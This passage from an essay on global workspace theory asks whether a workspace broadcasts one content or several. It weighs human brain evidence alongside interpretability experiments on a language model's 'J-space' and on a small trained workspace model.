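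The last possibility is that the contents take turns quickly. If each broadcast lasts 150 milliseconds, a cycle through four items takes 600 milliseconds, and each item is absent for 450 milliseconds of the cycle. A person might not notice the gaps, and slow measurements would show all four items as present. *Visual attention* (2026) describes a similar problem with averaging across trials. If people attend to the left on half the trials and to the right on the other half, the average makes them seem to attend to both sides at once.

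Xie and colleagues' method can't rule out rapid alternation, because a neuron's glow fades much more slowly than its electrical activity. *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that rhythmic activity helps bind each new item to its place in a sequence, and that this breaks down on trials with errors. Timing therefore plays a part in the code, but the rhythm could control how items enter memory without switching between them afterwards.

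Alternation would also weaken the claim that the workspace's contents are stable. If more items take turns in the workspace, each has shorter turns or longer gaps between them.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

We could test these explanations by recording from many brain areas at once, to within a few milliseconds, while a person remembers two unrelated items. The areas would have to include receivers, such as those for language, evaluation and movement, because finding both items in the prefrontal cortex would not show that they reach other areas.

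| Explanation | What the recordings should show |
|---|---|
| The workspace broadcasts both items | Both are readable in most receivers at the same moment |
| It broadcasts one and the other is in storage | One is readable in most receivers, and the other only locally until it is needed |
| The items alternate | Each is readable in most receivers, but at different moments |
| The items form one chunk | Both are readable at the same moment, but people lose or change them together |

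Testing whether the limit lies in choosing responses requires a task without them. We could extend Sergent and colleagues' passive listening task to two faint, unrelated stimuli, such as a vowel and a picture. If each stimulus produces the late, high-activity brain response on half the trials when it appears alone, and the two don't affect each other, both should produce it on a quarter of the trials when they appear together. If the workspace admits only one content at a time, the two responses should almost never occur at the same moment. If they occurred together on 10 per cent of trials, that would suggest that the stimuli compete without excluding each other.

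The test would have to control for alertness, which varies from trial to trial. High alertness would make the late brain responses to both stimuli more likely on the same trials, which could hide some competition between them. The late response to each stimulus would also have to appear outside its own sensory areas. If both contents reached many receivers at once when participants didn't have to respond, but one was delayed when both required a response, the critics would be right about where the bottleneck lies.

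### A need or a fact about cortex

Current human evidence best fits a workspace that gives one demanding task priority at a time while several other items remain ready for use. Researchers don't yet know whether those items are also broadcast. Even if only one item is broadcast at a time, that limit could be a side effect of how the cortex is wired rather than a requirement for a workspace. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace theorists justify the broadcast by the flexibility it provides, not by a need to choose between contents.

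Differences between people could help show what the limit is for. In Marti and colleagues' experiment, six of the 18 people with usable behavioural results missed fewer than 10 per cent of the letters at the shortest interval. If excluding the second content protects the receivers, people who blink less might make more errors of other kinds, such as confusing the two targets. If they don't, at least this part of the limit probably protects nothing. However, they still show the refractory delay, so they may have a longer-lasting sensory store rather than a workspace that holds more.

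Comparisons between species would be more informative. Zacks and Jablonka argue that fish, which have no neocortex, have a workspace in a region related to the hippocampus. If fish also had to process one content at a time, the limit could not depend on the wiring of the neocortex. But their evidence comes from anatomy and learning, and does not include measurements of how many contents a fish can broadcast. Fish and mammals could also have inherited any shared limit from a common ancestor.

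A similar limit in octopuses, whose complex brains evolved separately, would be better evidence of a functional need. Even then, the limit might come from a constraint that all nervous systems share, such as the energy that neurons use, and that constraint might not apply to an artificial workspace.

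## What a language model's workspace does with rival contents

Recordings that could show how many contents a workspace broadcasts are hard to make in people, but researchers can record every number a language model computes and change any of them. A team at the AI company Anthropic did this with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Nobody had built a workspace into the model or trained it to choose a single winner, so how it handles rival contents developed during training.

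### Words the model is poised to say

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer. Its output is mostly nonsense in the earlier layers because the directions that represent a word change with depth.

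The team's *Jacobian lens* corrects for this change. Suppose we slightly increase one number in the stream at some layer. Many numbers in the final layer then shift a little, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix is a table of all these shifts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 samples of text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t

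Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the scoring matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one context and leaves a general tendency to produce a word. For example, a push towards "spider" also makes "eight" more likely in a sentence about counting legs, but not in most texts.

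The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so a sum of enough word directions could reproduce almost any state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the states they can build from a few word directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of the stream accounts for at most 10 per cent of its variation.

The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through the model. The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache counts the sampled layers instead, so its layers 9 to 13 are layers 38 to 54 here. The lens gives readable words from about layer 38, and after about layer 92 it mostly gives the next token. The researchers treat the layers in between as the workspace.

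### Why the J-space resembles a workspace

The main evidence comes from an editing experiment. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in its J-space, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, with the rest of the stream unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6.

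One edit can also affect many kinds of processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When the same edit replaced "France" with "China", the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Had the model stored the country four times, once for each type of question, changing one of those copies could have altered only one answer.

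The swap was less reliable for other concepts. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the answer followed the swap 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. This suggests that a content's influence on its receivers can be a matter of degree, as Dennett held, though the model may also represent small numbers in directions that the lens misses.

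A word can be readable in the J-space without being used. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence that interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, although only two depended on it. Counting the words in the J-space may therefore overstate how many contents receivers are using.

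The J-space also has connections suited to a broadcast. In the middle layers, the blocks that do much of each layer's processing amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, specialise in copying J-space contents to later tokens. When the researchers disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept inserted into its J-space fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

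The J-space has no self-amplifying loop like the one that produces ignition in the neuronal theory. Information moves forward through the layers, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, so a content can persist without one.

### Half of one country and half of another

The researchers tested how the model handles rival contents by filling the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α) of country B plus α of country A. They varied α from 0 to 1 for each of the 640 combinations of 16 country pairs and 40 sentences.

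At every layer, the researchers measured how far the state had moved along the line from pure B to pure A. A state that tracked the input would be 40 per cent of the way along when α was 0.4. The state roughly followed this pattern in the early layers. From about layer 38, it sat close to one end or the other and jumped between them as α crossed a threshold. A small change in the mixture near the threshold could replace one country with the other, while a much larger change elsewhere had little effect.

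The researchers measured the sharpness of the jump as the change in α that moved the state from 10 to 90 per cent of the way along the line. If the state tracked α perfectly, this change would be 0.8. The change was large in early layers and fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. It was somewhat smaller for the J-space part of the state than for the rest, and it stopped falling at an earlier layer.

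A sharp threshold in each trial could still leave many balanced mixtures in the middle. For each pair of countries, the researchers therefore chose the α that was most ambiguous on average and examined each of the 40 sentences separately. In early layers, nearly all the states were close to the midpoint. About halfway through the model, most J-space states were close to one country or the other, while many states outside J-space were still near the midpoint. Somewhat deeper, the states inside and outside J-space had each split into two groups, and the J-space groups were more distinct.

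This is good evidence that the model doesn't keep an even blend of two rivals in its workspace. It also fits the soft-thinking experiments, where the stronger of two blended tokens took over after a few layers. But both sets of experiments used inputs that never appeared in the models' training. A network that corrects small errors in familiar words might repair the mixture as if it were a damaged copy of one country, much as an attractor network does.

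The comparison with human ignition is a loose one. Sergent and colleagues played people the same faint vowel many times, and the brain's late response was sometimes high and sometimes low, whereas the language model's two groups came from different sentences. Presumably, some contexts slightly favoured one country and the network amplified the difference. Running the same sentence through the model again would give the same state, because the only random step is picking a token to write.

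The experiment also tested a choice between contents, whereas ignition is the sudden entry of previously absent content. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing this more closely by showing a model an image at increasing contrast. If entry is all-or-none, the J-space should switch on suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. The mixed-country experiment gives only a hint about entry. A few layers into the model, the country's name already appeared in the lens readout for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones, and by layer 38 it appeared for even the most ambiguous inputs.

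### Does the workspace do the settling?

If a single content wins because the broadcast needs one, we would expect only the workspace to settle. These results only partly support that. The rest of the stream, which makes up most of the model's activity, also settled on one country, though later and less sharply. By the middle of the workspace layers, it too had split into two groups.

Similar behaviour seems to be common in transformers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues had earlier moved gradually from one input to another and found that the middle layers stayed nearly constant for a while and then changed abruptly. They divided the space of possible inputs into stable regions with sharp borders, without referring to a workspace. A network may develop such regions because treating slightly different inputs alike is useful, whether or not the network broadcasts the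 result.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the workspace selects the winner. Most of the sharpening occurred between layers 21 and 42, but the J-space carries little readable content before layer 38. The earlier layers may have largely chosen the country already and passed the workspace a single candidate. Binocular rivalry raised the same question about whether the workspace in people selects the winner or receives it.

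The lens may miss part of the real workspace, because it has only one direction per token and is least reliable in early layers. Some of the settling outside the J-space could belong to that missing part. Alternatively, the J-space could settle first and cause the rest of the stream to settle, which would fit the order the researchers observed about halfway through the model.

The researchers already have a method that could test the second reply. In other experiments, they held chosen J-space strengths fixed while the rest of the network ran normally. They could hold the two countries at equal strength in the J-space and check whether the rest of the stream still settled. If it did, the settling would not depend on the workspace.

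### Why 25 directions are not 25 contents

The claim that the J-space holds about 25 concepts comes from rebuilding the stream out of word directions, adding one at a time. In the workspace layers, after about 25 word directions, another one typically improved the match no more than a random direction would.

The number is a poor count of contents because it can be too high or too low. One idea can need several tokens, as when "prompt injection" (text that tries to hijack a model) appears as "prompt" and "injection". Other ideas have no single-token name and may not appear. The lens also gives an unordered list. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has attached the legs to the spider, so we can't use the list to judge how well the workspace handles binding.

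A second experiment came closer to counting contents. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers applied the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number did not grow as the list went on, because older words dropped out. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

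Related words behaved very differently. After the model had read only "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few words of a list from one category, nearly all 80 words were present, including those the model had not yet read. Because the model couldn't have been remembering words it hadn't seen, the researchers conclude that it was representing the category through the words that belong to it.

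The members of such a category mostly count as parts of one content under the independence test, because they enter and leave together. Six unrelated words are more likely to be six separate contents. But the measure has only 25 places at each layer, so if each unrelated word brings four related words with it, five such groups fill them all. The researchers found the same general pattern when they varied the cut-off, so the contrast between related and unrelated lists is more reliable than the exact numbers.

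The workspace holds six words across the layers but one or two at each layer, so its content may not be the same for every receiver. Later layers receive what earlier layers write, and layer 45 may receive different words from layer 85. The same word can also have different uses at different depths. In one test, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name the country or, in another version, name any other country. Removing the "France" direction from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both versions.

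So a content can reach the receivers that control avoidance at one depth and those that prepare speech at another, and it may change between the two.

### How a new topic clears the old one

When one list switched from eight animals to eight colours, colours dominated the readout after a single colour word, and most of the animals had gone. The same happened in longer lists made of four blocks of 20 words. Each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next category's arrival.

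Individual words remained in the J-space well after the model read them, as long as the category stayed the same. New content removed them, not the passage of tokens alone. The J-space is therefore somewhat stable, and its contents compete for room.

The displacement of animals by colours does not show that a new topic excludes the old one. The model was reading a list, so the current category was the best guide to the next word and there was no reason to keep the animals. A better test would be a task that rewards the model for keeping both topics. If colours still displaced animals there, the result would seem to support a stronger kind of singularity than the mixed countries do, because animals and colours are not rivals and both can be true or useful at once.

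The model could also still retrieve the animals. It has a separate residual stream for every token, and attention can retrieve what earlier layers wrote at any previous token. When the model reads "green", the states in which "shark" filled the J-space still exist a few tokens back. Human working memory has no store this reliable. The workspace now contains colours if it is the J-space at the current token, but it contains both categories if it includes every token that attention can reach. Under the second definition, it may hold thousands of contents from a single long text.

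### Two things in mind while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a reason to keep two contents. They had it copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on two other things. In one version, these were citrus fruits and farm animals. In the other, they were a concept such as citrus fruits and a sum, 3² − 2. The model's output was just the copied sentence, but the lens showed the other contents in the J-space.

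When both tasks involved concepts, words for both could appear at the same token and layer. At "ook" in "crookedly", for example, words for fruits and animals alternated down the ranking. When one task involved a concept and the other a sum, the fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". The researchers then measured how often one task's words ranked in the top ten at a token where the other task's words also did. For comparison, they took the second task's words from a separate run in which the model had only that task.

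| What the model held in mind | Chance of finding the second at the same token | Chance when the second was the only task |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts hardly interfered with each other. They are two contents under the independence test, because the presence of one barely predicts the presence of the other. If the J-space at one token and layer is a workspace, this result counts against strict singularity.

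The concept and the computed answer mostly did not appear together. The comparison may exaggerate this a little, because doing two tasks also made the answer less likely to appear anywhere in the sentence. The answer reached the top five at some point in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72 per cent when there was also a concept. If its chance of appearing at each token fell in the same proportion, the expected figure would drop from 0.29 to about 0.22, which is still much higher than the observed 0.09. The real fall at each token may have been larger than this rough correction assumes.

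The two tasks seem to take turns, as in the human dual-task limit. But the interference was modest and mainly affected the computation.

The difference between the two versions is a clue to what causes exclusion. A concept only has to be present, but a sum has to be worked out in steps. In an earlier test, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at a deeper layer. A calculation might therefore need the workspace for several layers in a row, and other words could disturb it. This would be a version of Premise 4 that applies only to contents the system is working on. The researchers suggest more generally that difficulty decides whether two contents can share a token. They didn't test two sums at once, or an easy sum against a hard one, which would help separate these explanations.

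None of these experiments required the model to use both concepts while it held them, since it could copy the sentence without either. They show that two contents can be present together, but not that two sets of receivers can act on them at the same moment. To test this, researchers could ask the model for a fruit and an animal at the end, then edit one of the two directions and check whether only the matching answer changed.

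### One state of mind or several?

Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with the Anthropic team while it was still running experiments, and in their commentary they mark what they added afterwards. In their first draft, they argued that the team had shown limited capacity but not competitive, all-or-none entry. They also predicted that holding two concepts in mind would produce interference, as it does in people.

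After the new analyses, they accepted that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation of one possibility when the evidence is ambiguous. They also pointed to the moderate drop in performance when a concept was combined with arithmetic, but said it was still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. The result for two held concepts is harder to reconcile with their prediction, because the concepts hardly interfered with each other.

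The proposal that the J-space contains a single "state of mind" fits the word lists well, because a category behaves as one thing and a new category replaces it abruptly. It doesn't fit the fruits and farm animals well, since each was present almost independently of the other. In a later summary, the researchers put the number of coherent ideas at a few rather than one, with one or two per layer and about six in total.

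In another commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also doubt that we can count contents by counting directions, and they ask whether the model has a single stream of contents. The second point matters more here, because the claim that a workspace holds only one content is about one workspace at one moment, and in a transformer we can choose what counts as either. The number of contents rises as we include more layers, and counting over all the tokens that attention can reach gives no useful limit.

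Dehaene and Naccache also concede, on Premise 2, that the J-space shares its units with the model's non-conscious contents, and that a network can pack sparse concepts into shared dimensions "without interference". They expect that the brain, under different physical constraints, evolved dedicated workspace neurons instead, but they regard this as an implementation detail. If so, garbling can't be the general reason for a single winner, even in the view of two of that idea's main defenders.

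Anthropic released the code for the lens and a demonstration on models whose weights are public, so other researchers can now check these results on other models. Repeating the experiments with mixed countries and word lists on many public models would show whether the limit of one or two words per layer changes with the width of the stream. If Premise 2 is right, the limit should change, because a wider channel leaves more room between contents.

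### One message, three receivers

The France experiment showed that one content can serve several receivers, but it didn't show several receivers using that content together, because each question had a separate prompt. He and Wu (2026) tested this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, using a small language model they built around a workspace. The model has 6.9 million parameters and four modules, which can exchange information only through the broadcast.

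One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine their messages. In the original world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers took the first module's message from the second world and put it into the original world's broadcast.

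The answer would be "room" if the receiver didn't use the message, "kitchen" if the message already contained the answer and the receiver just passed it on, and "hospital" if the message contained "Bill" and the receiver looked Bill up in its own memory. The models answered "hospital" or its equivalent in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent before the change.

The message worked by changing what the receiver looked up. When the researchers left the new message in place but restored the receiver's original memory query, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. This kind of broadcast resembles a search term that each receiver can apply to a different memory.

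Another version showed uniformity clearly. One module sent its message to three receivers, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. Replacing the message made all three give the right new answer from their own memories in 84 per cent of 1,024 trials, compared with 3 per cent without the replacement. The models got all three answers right in only 85 per cent of ordinary trials, so most of the failures were probably ordinary mistakes.

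He and Wu also found that a network can have a broadcast without using it. They trained a similar model in which one module could read all the facts. The model answered every question correctly, but replacing its broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers. Even a single clear winner in that broadcast would not have affected the answers. For the same reason, we need edits like the France swap to know which contents of the J-space matter.

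### What happens without competition

The broadcast in these models is a weighted sum of the modules' messages, so it could be a blend. The modules compete for weight, and one option is to send nothing. In a set of models that He and Wu trained on less data, training produced something close to a single winner. At the critical step, the module with the needed fact received, on average, 96 to more than 99 per cent of the weight.

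The researchers then trained matching models without the competition, fixing the weight at one fifth for each of the four modules and the empty option. This comes close to testing whether exclusion helps the receivers. The table gives the number of cases out of 2,048.

| Measure | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct answers with the broadcast off | 488 | 495 |
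| Answers that followed one replaced message | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Answers that followed three replaced messages | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The models with equal weights were practically as accurate as the models with competition, and they depended on the broadcast just as much. A single message had somewhat less influence in the equal-weight models, but replacing the module's messages in all three rounds that the receivers read had the same effect in both kinds of model. Competition had concentrated the information in one message without making the receivers more successful.

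The receivers apparently learned to read the kind of broadcast they had trained with. When the researchers took models trained with competition and cut the weight of the replaced message to 0.3, the message had only about half its usual effect. The models with equal weights worked well with a weight of 0.2 because they had trained only with that weight.

This workspace broadcasts a mixture to receivers that use it, which counts against the claim that every workspace needs a single winner. The example is limited, though, because only two of the four modules had any facts to send, the worlds contained only four people, four objects and four places, and the messages in the mixture were not rivals. If one module had sent "Jeff has the football" while another sent "Bill has the football", equal weights might have made the receiver look up both people and mix their locations.

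He and Wu describe workspace-like representations in large models as the natural next target for their tests. A test of rival contents would force "France" and "China" to equal strength throughout the J-space, then ask the model for the capital, the language and the continent. Three answers about the same country would show that the receivers can converge on one country without help from the broadcast. Mixed answers such as "Beijing", "French" and "Asia" would be the failure that Premise 3 predicts.
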